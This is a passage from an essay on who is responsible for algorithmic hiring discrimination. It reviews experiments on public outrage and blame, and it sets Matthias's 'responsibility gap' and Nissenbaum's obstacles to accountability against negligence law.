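Employers have a reason to offer that excuse, because it seems to work on the public. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies using cases of sex discrimination in hiring. Participants included online volunteers, a roughly representative sample and technology workers. They felt less outrage when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and were less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable.

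The researchers traced the difference to motive. Participants did not think of an algorithm as prejudiced, and prejudice was part of what angered them about discrimination. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when their employees did. Ordinary moral judgement therefore resembles a treatment claim more than an impact claim, because people judge discrimination less harshly when they find no hostile motive behind it.

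Xu, Yu and Peng, psychologists in China, found a similar pattern in *Algorithmic discrimination causes less desire for moral punishment than human discrimination* (2022). In six experiments, people wanted to punish discrimination less when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was. People who tended to attribute human qualities to algorithms had a stronger desire to punish. This fits the explanation based on motive, but it also suggests that reactions may change as people get used to assistants that talk like humans.

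Opacity may affect public judgments of blame less than one would expect. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants. Whether an AI system could be explained did not affect how much participants blamed the system, its developers or its users. They blamed the developers and users more when they thought the outcome was unfair or harmful. A company that argues its model is a black box may therefore avoid little blame because of the opacity, beyond whatever it avoids by having used a machine at all.

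These experiments asked people to react to short descriptions of events that had not affected them. Someone who has lost a job may react differently, and the public anger over Amazon's recruiting models and Gemini's pictures shows that people can still be angry when a machine produced the result. The findings about legal liability also apply to only some trials. Under Title VII, juries can hear claims of intentional discrimination, but judges normally decide disparate-impact claims and have been trained to set motive aside.

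### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that in some cases it would be wrong to blame anyone for what a machine does. In his view, people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can control it and know enough to predict it. The maker of an ordinary machine usually meets both conditions. But a machine that learns from experience changes its behaviour in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict, even in principle. Matthias thought it would be unjust to hold them responsible, and that the machine could not take responsibility either. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that sometimes no one is responsible for their behaviour.

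His argument fits best where a system keeps learning after its release, which many of the systems in dispute do not. Developers can train a hiring model, leave it unchanged and test it repeatedly before anyone relies on it. They may be unable to predict what it will do with a particular résumé, but they can measure whether it favours men. Negligence law has long distinguished between foreseeing a kind of harm and foreseeing who will suffer it, so a builder who leaves a hole in the pavement can be liable without knowing who will fall into it.

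Choosing to use a system that nobody can explain is also an act, and the people who do so know when they choose it that they lack an explanation. They can test the system, limit it to less important decisions or do without it. Kroll's complaint about "inscrutable" systems is based on the same point.

Helen Nissenbaum, who helped to classify bias in computer systems, described the temptation to plead ignorance in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She identified four obstacles to holding people to account: the "many hands" that build a system, the acceptance of bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies' ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. Three of the four concern how people organise their work and excuse themselves, so they would remain even if every model were perfectly readable. Workday's filings illustrate the problem of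 many hands without appealing to complexity.

Blaming the employer for deploying a system does not completely close the gap in responsibility. An administrator may have approved the system after reading a brochure, while the people who understood the risks worked for another company. It would also be unfair to blame developers for an obscure harm that they missed despite a careful search, and doing so might discourage others from looking.

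Nissenbaum recommended strict liability for the producers of some software, partly because it would encourage them to take more care. She also distinguished the duty to compensate a victim from accountability for what went wrong. A city in Amsterdam's position could pay an applicant for a delayed benefit without finding that its data scientists were prejudiced or careless.
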